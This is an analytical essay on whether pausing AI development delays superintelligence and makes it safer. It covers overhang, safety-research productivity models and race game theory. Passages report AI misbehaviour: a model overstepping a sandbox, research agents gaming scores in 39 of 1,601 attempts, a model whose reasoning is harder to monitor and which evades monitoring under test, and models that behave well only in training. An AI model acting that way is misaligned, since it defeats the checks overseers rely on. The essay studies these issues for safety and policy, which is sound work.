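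Five months is probably too high an estimate of the delay from a short moratorium. Some projects would only start later, others would move to another state or country, and better algorithms would make up for some of the missing chips. A moratorium of several years could cause a much longer delay, since additions of computing capacity might then stop growing. In either case the effect would come slowly, because a ban on new approvals leaves existing data centres running and may spare those already under construction.

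Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, explains in Mint how a construction pause could slow research. Companies use the same scarce chips to serve customers and to develop new models. If they expect fewer chips, he argues, their investors will make them spend less on development, because serving customers brings in revenue. That seems right for a company that has to justify its costs soon. But a company convinced that whoever builds the first self-improving model will win everything might limit its customers' use instead.

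War has so far done less damage than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders feared. The United States began a campaign against Iran in February 2026, and by October oil cost about $114 a barrel and European gas had briefly reached three times its pre-war price. Yet Heffernan (2026) reports in *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* that the four largest cloud companies still planned about $730 billion of capital spending for the year, and that Nvidia's shares rose 23 percent between late February and late October. He thinks the binding limits are now power, electrical transformers and grid connections.

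This is a weak test of their 30 percent estimate, because they were worried mainly about Taiwan, whose factories make the chips, and Iran makes none. The war may even have strengthened demand for AI, much as earlier wars gave governments reasons to pay for computers. American forces used an AI-assisted targeting system in missions against 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

### Pressure for speed

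Social factors also bring the date forward. Rajan describes several motives for hurrying. Many developers believe that the first company with a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead. He doubts this because rivals have repeatedly caught up within months, but the belief affects what companies do either way. The heads of the laboratories do not trust one another with so much power. According to Sözcü, Kokotajlo says they fear that a rival who reached AGI first could become a dictator. Fear that China will catch up gives politicians a reason to resist restrictions.

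President Trump, who could veto a moratorium, vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. AI companies also face financial pressure not to slow down. Those that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing need revenue soon, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since November.

An estimate of social delay therefore depends on the baseline. In the earlier model of a fixed amount of work, suppose that public enthusiasm and investment double the rate of work and that regulation then reduces it by a tenth. Work that would have taken 20 years now takes about 11. Society has delayed the work by about one year compared with a world that has the investment but no regulation, and has sped it up by nearly nine years compared with a world that has neither. People who say that society is holding AI back usually count only the restrictions, because they treat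 the investment as a given.

### What a steady trend can show

One could try to estimate the delay from how fast AI has improved. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale for comparing models over time. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the trend of about 14 since September 2024. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Bogaart and colleagues say is above the trend before Astra. The 7-point gain over Astra took about two months, but would have taken about six at the trend rate.

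So the index shows no sign of a slowdown in the months when the companies were pausing, but this does not mean that the pauses had no effect. At 15 points a year, a six-week delay would lower the index by 1.7 points, much less than the jump from Astra to Fable 5.2. The index also records only the best model from any company, so it would not show a pause at OpenAI if Anthropic released something better. And Anthropic's delay concerns an unfinished model, so it could not have affected a score in November.

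Social obstacles could cause a substantial delay even if the index rises steadily. Suppose that AI's help with research had raised the underlying rate from 15 to 20 points a year, while pauses and shortages reduced that rate by a quarter. The index would still rise by 15 points a year, showing neither the acceleration nor the delay. METR's report makes such an acceleration plausible. To measure the delay, one would need to know how fast the index would have risen without the obstacles, which can't be determined from its past values.

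Epoch AI now calculates the index with a statistical model that measures uncertainty better (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so comparisons between scores from before and after the change require care. A high score may also exaggerate how useful a model is. Zvi Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and he says in *AI #197* that he still mostly uses an older Anthropic model. If Naam is right about OpenAI's internal work, progress on real tasks may have slowed while the index rose, though his figures cannot show whether pauses contributed.

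Comparisons between companies that paused and companies that did not are hard to interpret because companies do not pause at random. OpenAI stopped because its agents were capable enough to do serious harm, so a company that pauses may well be one that was moving unusually fast. OpenAI says its pauses set it back significantly, but two months later its new model matched Anthropic's on the index, and Anthropic had paused some of its work too.

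Companies' own schedules would be better evidence than trend lines, which can't measure individual delays directly. Anthropic, for example, knows when it planned to start pretraining its next model and when it actually starts, and the difference is the delay in starting. Embedded evaluators could collect such dates from every major developer. They would also need to compare planned and actual finishing dates, since a company that starts six weeks late with more chips or better methods may finish only three weeks late.

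## Whether extra time makes superintelligence safer

Whether a pause makes anyone safer depends on the rate of safety progress, the fraction by which the probability of catastrophe falls in each year of waiting. Records of planned and actual dates would show only how long the pause delayed a company. Bostrom's timing rule requires this rate of safety progress as an input, and every other argument for hurrying or waiting assumes one, if only tacitly. The economist Gan (2026) observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes.

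Guesses about how quickly extra time reduces the risk differ widely. McAleese's guess is one percentage point a year from a starting risk of 50 percent, which is a 2 percent reduction in the risk. The scenario in Gan's paper, which builds on judgements by the AI Futures Project, implies a reduction of about 64 percent a year. In the earlier waiting model, with a launch risk of 20 percent and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait more than 70 years at McAleese's rate and about 5 years at Gan's. The first year of waiting would lower the launch risk by 0.4 percentage points at McAleese's rate and by 13 at Gan's.

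### Why nobody has measured the rate

Researchers can't measure how much extra time reduces the danger of superintelligence the way they measure the effect of seat-belt laws, by counting deaths before and after. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, and if a launch killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect the data. Expert estimates are a poor substitute. The danger is 75 percent in the AI Futures Project's worked example, while surveys that Gan cites found medians of 5 to 10 percent among AI researchers. A year of research would probably change either figure by less than the difference between them.

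Test results are easier to get, but they can mislead. Mythos 5.2 overstepped the limits of Anthropic's weakened sandbox less than a tenth as often as Mythos 5 had about five months earlier. That doesn't mean the probability of catastrophe is falling as fast, which would cut it by more than 99 percent in a year. Models may recognise the test, and a model can give up one kind of misbehaviour while keeping others.

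A better measurement would apply safety methods from different years to the same model. Developers could take a new model, train one copy with the best safety methods of November 2025 and another with those of November 2026, and have testers look for failures that neither set of methods was designed to fix. If the first copy failed seriously in 40 of 1,000 long tasks and the second in 30, a year of research would have removed a quarter of those failures. Repeating the experiment on larger models would show whether the benefit shrinks as models improve. Even then, experiments on present models cannot settle which failures could lead to catastrophe in a far more capable system.

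### What people could do with the time

The simplest reason to expect extra time to help is that much research has to be done in sequence, so adding staff cannot replace adding months. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Capability researchers get faster feedback, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability. If so, slowing capability work gives alignment a chance to catch up.

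Tests also take time to build. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test modelled on it. With longer gaps between models, developers could more often turn what they learn from one model into a test for the next. Governments, too, need time to hire inspectors, pass laws and find out which rules companies can evade.

A pause also frees people and chips, and its effect on safety research depends on how they are used. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. If the capability share goes to safety research during a pause, safety research has eleven times as much computing power but progresses only about twice as fast, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. If all the chips go to serving customers instead, safety research slows to half its usual speed. These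 figures are assumptions, but they illustrate how a law that stops training without specifying how the freed chips are used could slow safety research as well.

During its pauses in 2026, OpenAI moved work into more secure computing environments and gave priority to safety and alignment work. This is some evidence that a company will favour safety research when it has to choose. It also means some safety work had to wait for the move.

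### Belrose's case against a pause

In a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI, Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that researchers align a system by repeatedly observing its behavior and correcting it, and that a pause would interrupt this process. Researchers would have to test their ideas on models no more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which she thought they could already align quite well.

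As historical evidence, she cited the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and sometimes ran small experiments. She thought they achieved very little and spread several misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions.

This history supports her argument less clearly than she suggests. One of the advances she praises most is Christiano's method of training models on people's judgements, but he and his colleagues tried it on video games and simulated robots in 2017, three years before GPT-3. Progress was also slow because the field was tiny, not only because it lacked advanced models.

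Belrose was also optimistic about alignment itself, because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how each number affects the model's performance and adjusts it slightly to improve that performance. She thought a model could hardly hide a plan to kill people from this process, because training would tend to remove such a plan, since it would not improve performance.

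A commenter replied that existing tools could not reliably distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in training and would turn on people elsewhere. This is a good objection, because two such models could give equally good answers in training and so get the same scores. Belrose expected training to favour simple solutions that carry over to new situations, and she thought the record of language models supported her. The question is still open, but the commenter's worry is harder to dismiss because some models say they suspect they are being tested.

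Her main argument has held up better than her optimism. Researchers have learned things from later models that they could not have learned from GPT-4, such as how hundreds of agents might coordinate an attack, and a pause in 2023 would have delayed those lessons. But she wrote that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that a chatbot's good behaviour is weak evidence of how agents will behave when they work on their own.

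The argument is also mainly about when to pause. It is strong when researchers have little left to learn from existing models, and weak when developers admit they cannot yet align the models they have, as in late 2026. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a review of the debate, describes a "surgical pause" just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers would have the most informative systems to study. Bostrom's later multiphase model supports similar timing. Under either proposal, people might pass the right moment before they recognised it.

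### How an overhang would build up

Belrose's other main argument is that a pause may end with a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Most pause proposals forbid large training runs but let engineers go on designing better chips. Companies may also build data centres, and researchers may find methods that need less computing power. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this, so their next models may be far more capable than their last. Researchers would then never study the systems in between and would have little time to correct what goes wrong.

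Suppose a developer's largest training run uses 100 units of effective computing power, a measure that counts both chips and better methods. The amount it could use doubles every year. A law then forbids larger runs for three years.

| Largest training run | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
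| Pause on training, lifted at once | 100 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Pause that also slows chips and methods | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Pause on training, limit then triples each year | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 6,400 |

If the government lifts the pause all at once, the developer jumps from 100 units to 800 in year 3, the same year it would have reached 800 without the law. The pause causes no delay after it ends, and it makes the next increase more abrupt, so researchers lose the chance to study models trained with 200 and 400 units.

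If the pause also slows progress in chips and methods, so that they double the available power only once in three years, the jump is much smaller and the 800-unit model arrives two years late. If the government instead raises the limit in stages, researchers can study some intermediate models, but, as Belrose points out, the runs still grow faster than they would have without a pause. A limit that only doubled each year would avoid this problem, but it would never catch up with what the developer could afford, so it would have to be permanent.

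The size of any overhang depends on what keeps growing during a pause. Belrose assumes that chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 16-fold in ten years. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity companies add has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate, a 16-fold increase takes only about three years. A ten-year pause would still provide about seven extra years if nothing else accumulated.

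She also argues that each increase in computing power improves AI less than the last, so sudden leaps are unlikely if there is no pause. The same diminishing returns would also make the leap after a pause smaller.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Against argument from overhang risk* makes a far more alarming estimate, that after a three-year pause developers could train a model with about 32,000 times as much effective computing power. Better chips would contribute a factor of 64, better methods another 64 and larger budgets 8. But the chip figure assumes three new generations in three years, each four times as good as the last. With Belrose's doubling time, chips would improve by a factor of only 2.3 over the same period.

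The post replies that a pause would also shrink the inputs. If AI companies could not train larger models, they would buy fewer chips, investors would pay for fewer factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Commenters answer that companies would still need chips to run existing models for customers. One of them thinks a pause on only the largest training runs would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem. The commenters' view seems closer to the truth in 2026, when AI has many paying users.

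An overhang also takes time from safety researchers only if developers pass through the last stages before superintelligence faster than they would have without a pause. If those stages would have taken two years without a pause but take six months after one, researchers lose 18 months with the most informative systems. If the stages still take two years, because experiments and construction have to follow one another, researchers lose nothing and keep the time the pause gave them.

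### What history suggests

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) reports a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress, the technology's main input kept improving, and progress then jumped. The search found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend.

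AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such leaps are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. Investors and talented students move elsewhere while a ban lasts. And if a technology accounts for much of the demand for its main input, a ban also slows progress on that input.

The third reason explains why the racing example fits so well. Drivers bought almost no jet engines, so a pause in racing did nothing to slow engine development. AI companies buy a great many advanced chips, so a complete halt to AI would probably slow chipmakers, though a halt to training alone might not. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) places the truth somewhere between a developer catching up completely after a pause and merely resuming its old rate of progress.

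### Limits that would avoid an overhang

Limits on chip production and data centres would prevent most of the hardware overhang, because developers would have less unused equipment when the pause ended. One commenter on the LessWrong post favours delaying chip factories for this reason. If a large factory opens five years late, nobody can quickly make up the lost production, but programmers can make up lost time much faster.

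Limits on algorithms are harder to enforce. A small team can test many ideas on ordinary equipment, and inspectors cannot see what people are thinking about. Lawmakers could limit the computing power used for training and lower the limit as methods improved. That would stop better methods from defeating the limit during the pause, but the methods would still be available afterwards.

A government could also limit how fast developers resume work after a pause. Gan describes a rule that would cap the share of a company's computing power used for capability research. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, it has four times as much after a one-year pause. Lowering capability research's share from the usual half to one-eighth would give that research the same amount of computing power as before the pause, so the company could follow its original schedule one year late. If methods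 improved during the pause, the share would have to be smaller.

### Whether an early pause wastes public support

Several people worry that governments will find it hard to pause twice. Like Bostrom, one commenter on the LessWrong post thinks an early pause could backfire, because safety advocates will lose credibility if they stop training runs that turn out to be harmless.

An early pause may be as likely to make later restrictions easier as harder. AI Impacts points out that when a temporary ban is due to end, the coalition that won it still exists and is now defending the status quo, while the restricted industry has less money and influence. An early pause could also teach governments how to inspect data centres.

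OpenAI's second pause of 2026 was broader than its first, which is some evidence that willingness to pause can grow. But the public did not choose either pause, and each followed new evidence of danger. Support can also fall when people study the details. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) describes how its author began as an advocate of pausing after the Hugging Face incident but became warier of the idea.

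### AI systems as alignment researchers

Belrose wrote about research by people, whereas Chen and colleagues, some of them from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, gave some of the work to AI agents. They chose ten known failures, including deception, invented facts, agreeing with a user's false belief, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. After seeing the score, it shared its results with the other agents and tried again. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or using test data, and a separate AI monitor checked the agents' code.

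The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the results. A method that left any test result unimproved scored zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by improving one result and neglecting another.

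For all ten failures, the leading method improved on the original model in a further test that the agents had not seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations designed to provoke it.

For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

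The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the researchers had one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it was probably partly due to luck.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

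These results suggest that AI can already make some safety research much faster and cheaper. They also give less reason to fear that researchers would have little to do during a pause, because existing agents could keep improving existing models. Belrose could fairly reply that the agents ran on a model far more capable than GPT-4, and that a pause in 2023 would have prevented anyone from building that model.

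The study shows much less about superintelligence. Each failure already had tests, so the agents could always measure their progress. A superintelligence might fail in ways that nobody has thought to test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. A model 4.7 times as large is also still a small step towards a system that surpasses people at nearly everything.

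Chen and colleagues found that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. But the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable agent might.

Automation could speed up capability research as much as alignment research. Superintelligence would then arrive sooner, with alignment no further advanced than it would have been without automation. The safety benefit comes from applying the agents to alignment faster than developers apply them to capability, and a pause on capability work would make this easier.

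Some safety methods may become less useful as models improve, including monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor. The evidence came largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show that Astra does this in ordinary use. But if later models reveal less in their written reasoning, a year spent improving such monitors may improve safety less than it seems to.

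### What a regulator can promise without knowing the rate

Gan imagines a regulator who wants to promise that the danger in any month will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of AI progress will arrive more than 12 months late, since a longer delay might let a rival overtake the leader. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project.

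Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the monthly hazard:

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of operating the current model for a month, k is the danger of each unit of further capability, and v is the number of units gained in a month. Slower progress reduces v but adds months of exposure to h. Every increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

The unknown quantity is how fast research increases S. Gan derives a standard value from the AI Futures Project's judgement that outside risk assessors, backed by a government cap, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. At that value, ordinary safety work removes 8.3 percent of the later hazard each month. Gan then examines how far below this the true value can be before the regulator has to break a promise.

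Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety knowledge, S, has to reach about 4.05. If safety research is as productive as the standard value assumes, the company could add at most 0.236 to S a month by devoting all its computing power to it, so reaching 4.05 would take at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as the standard value, no policy can meet both the danger ceiling and the limit on delay.

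That is a minimum, since a company that did only safety research would never build the final model. Gan finds a plan that works at 69 percent. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then uses one-eighth of its computing power to follow its original development schedule and the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, but customers receive no service for 30 months.

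| Research productivity, compared with the standard value | Can the regulator keep both promises? | Loss of service to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | |
| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown | |
| 69% | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 4.1% |

The model also gives little reason to delay a pause. At the standard value, moving capability researchers' computing power to safety for a year at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later pause does better. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger AI models make safety research much more productive and early knowledge loses much of its value. Even if productivity triples and half the early knowledge fades, the best pause, which begins after 9.2 months, leaves a 27 percent risk, only slightly less than the 30 percent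 for an immediate pause. However, all these pauses begin when AI models can already automate software engineering.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can do harm. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous models. But a one-year pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the company resumes with more computing power (an overhang) and passes through the dangerous stages faster. That result assumes that a step in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. People who fear an overhang reject this assumption.

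Gan's results also depend on early research continuing to protect people from later models. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete as models become more capable, the plan that starts with a year of safety research needs more than the standard productivity. OpenAI's trouble monitoring Astra is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Gan's standard value for the productivity of safety research may be far too high. If safety research removes only 10 percent of the risk each year, the middle rate in Bostrom's tables, its productivity is about a tenth of that value. Meeting the ceiling would then take at least 14 years, even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety research, so the regulator could not keep the delay within 12 months.

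## Whether rivals would undo a delay

Gan's regulator allows at most 12 months of delay, because a longer one might let a rival overtake the leader. Many opponents of slowing down think even 12 months is too long. They argue that if one developer or country slows down, another will build superintelligence first, so it will arrive almost as soon and its builder may be less careful.

If the rival carries on as before, a pause by the leader delays superintelligence by the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, its launch would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and its safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year. The rival's launch would carry a 30 percent risk. If the leader pauses for five months, the risk falls to 19.1 percent. If it pauses for seven, the rival launches first, so superintelligence is delayed by only six months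 and the risk rises to 30 percent. On these assumptions, a pause slightly longer than the lead is worse than no pause.

The objection is much weaker if the rival would also slow down or would be just as careful. Whether the rival would slow down depends on what each side wants.

### The payoff table

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

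| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A should therefore race whatever B does, and so should B, by the same reasoning. They end up with 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever each country ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as racing alone, both holding back, both racing, and holding back alone. Vinge assumes something close to this when he claims that a ban merely lets someone else get there first.

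Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise A's payoffs in three steps, and B's change in the same way.

| | Advocates' view | Racing is more dangerous | Winning is worth less | Cooperation is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| A races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They make the first change because the winner of a race can still lose control of its AI. A race could also cause a nuclear war, for instance if one country feared that the other's AI could find its submarines and destroy its ability to retaliate. These risks make a race worse for both countries, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

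The second change reflects doubt that the first country with AGI could dominate the others. It might need to be many steps ahead, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. People generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their table, racing never does worse than holding back and does better if the rival races, so a government that fears its rival will race would still race.

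Only the third change gives a country a positive reason to hold back. If cooperation brings shared safety research and a lower risk of war, each side prefers to hold back when the other does and to race when the other races. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B has more than a one-in-three chance of doing so. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the exact fraction means little.)

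Their last step assumes that two countries that both hold back would get shared research and mutual trust. That isn't automatic, and whether it is even possible is much of what the two camps dispute. But the table understates their case in one respect. If a small lead does not bring domination, falling slightly behind is less terrible, so the payoff for holding back alone should rise too. If it rose above 1, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced. The same would be true if extinction is much worse than a rival's victory, a possibility they mention but set aside.

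They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

### More rivals, and what they know about each other

Countries and companies also choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has an ability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and the winner's s is the probability that no disaster follows. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, calls the result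 a race to the bottom, because each firm that cuts safety encourages its competitors to cut theirs.

Suppose the teams know one another's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It will leave the leader alone only if

s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If enmity fell to 0.2, the leader could be completely safe. So better relations between rivals can improve safety as much as a longer lead.

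Additional teams usually shrink the gap between the best two. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the figures are 50 and 80 percent. Knowledge reduces the danger when a team discovers that it is far ahead and can be careful and still win, but here it adds more danger when teams discover that they are nearly level.

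*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that competition reduces safety. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows them down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off.

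Some invented numbers show how that can be rational. Suppose each company values a safe victory at 10, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −30, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and the loser −9. Two evenly matched companies each expect −5.5, so both would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one dropped out while its rival continued, it would expect −9, so both stay in.

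That reasoning depends on the rival being just as dangerous when it is alone. If it could then be more careful, and the risk fell below about 18 percent, dropping out would be the better choice. According to the three economists, a company that convincingly commits to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, as they explain in an account of the research by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of them work. They also think the model explains why heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on development, since a common rule would relieve the pressure on all of them.

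One of their results counts against simple limits on computing power. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work. In that case, limiting resources could delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

### When companies would slow down by themselves

In these models each company chooses only once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time and respond to each other. The companies care only about their profits. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and once the more advanced company's technology gets ahead of it, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end those profits.

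Suppose safety advances half as fast as a racing company. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both race, each company's profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both keep level with safety, profits grow at half that rate, so each company loses 0.5 in profit growth. If the leader slows down alone while its rival races to catch up, the leader's profits don't grow, so it loses 1.

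Each company compares these losses with the danger of racing, measured in the same units. If the danger is below 0.5, even two companies that trusted each other would rather race. If it is between 0.5 and 1, each will slow down if it expects the other to, and race if it expects a race, as in the stag hunt. If it is above 1, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so an unconditional race can't last.

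The low-risk case is the most worrying for the public. The companies count only their own lost profits, so a danger too small to make them slow down could still be far too large for everyone else. Slowing them would then require a law, because neither company would be interested in an agreement with the other.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a company can work on an internal model for months before its rival finds out, it can build a bigger lead by cheating. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if rivals find out soon enough. This is a reason to put outside evaluators inside companies. It also conflicts with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that knowledge is dangerous. The teams in their model cannot react to a rival's actions, whereas the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish cheating by racing.

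*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about high risk. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to build and deploy AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to end up worse off. Much of the difference probably comes from the prize. In this paper's model, the winner gains a decisive advantage over everyone, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies earn profits gradually and a follower can catch up. As in the payoff table, much depends on whether a small lead is enough to dominate.

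### How long one side could hold out

An American company acting alone could delay the frontier only slightly, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models were level on Epoch AI's capability index in November. Even when one company's released model is ahead, its lead may be smaller than it appears, because a rival may already be working on a better model.

A pause by the whole United States could last somewhat longer before China caught up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that an American pause might gain around six months, the low end of Amodei's range of six to twelve months. They thought the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence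 Research Institute (MIRI), as do Yudkowsky and Soares.

Test scores also show a gap. In late September, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with 58 points. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44, SiliconANGLE reported that month. The gap of about 12 points does not translate directly into a lead in months. All three Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and improve them, and no later agreement could recall the copies.

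These lags measure how soon a rival would reach the point where the leader stopped. The rival would then have to get from there to superintelligence without a leader to follow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that catching up is easier than moving ahead, partly because a company can train its own model on a competitor's answers. Chinese companies also have much less computing power than American ones. An American pause could therefore delay superintelligence by more than the six months it takes China to catch up.

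In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to race so that it could spend part of its lead on alignment at the critical moment. This resembles the kind of pause that Bostrom finds relatively attractive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he assumes China would not go to war to prevent an American monopoly, and that Washington would use the time for safety. The second assumption is especially doubtful if Chinese companies are only months behind, because an American government that wanted to win would see every month of caution as a risk.

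### MIRI's proposed treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an international halt to work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people go on using existing AI. The United States and China would lead the halt through an executive council that other countries could join, and the coalition would press the rest of the world to take part, with sanctions if necessary.

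The main limit concerns the total number of calculations used to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could legally retrain DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

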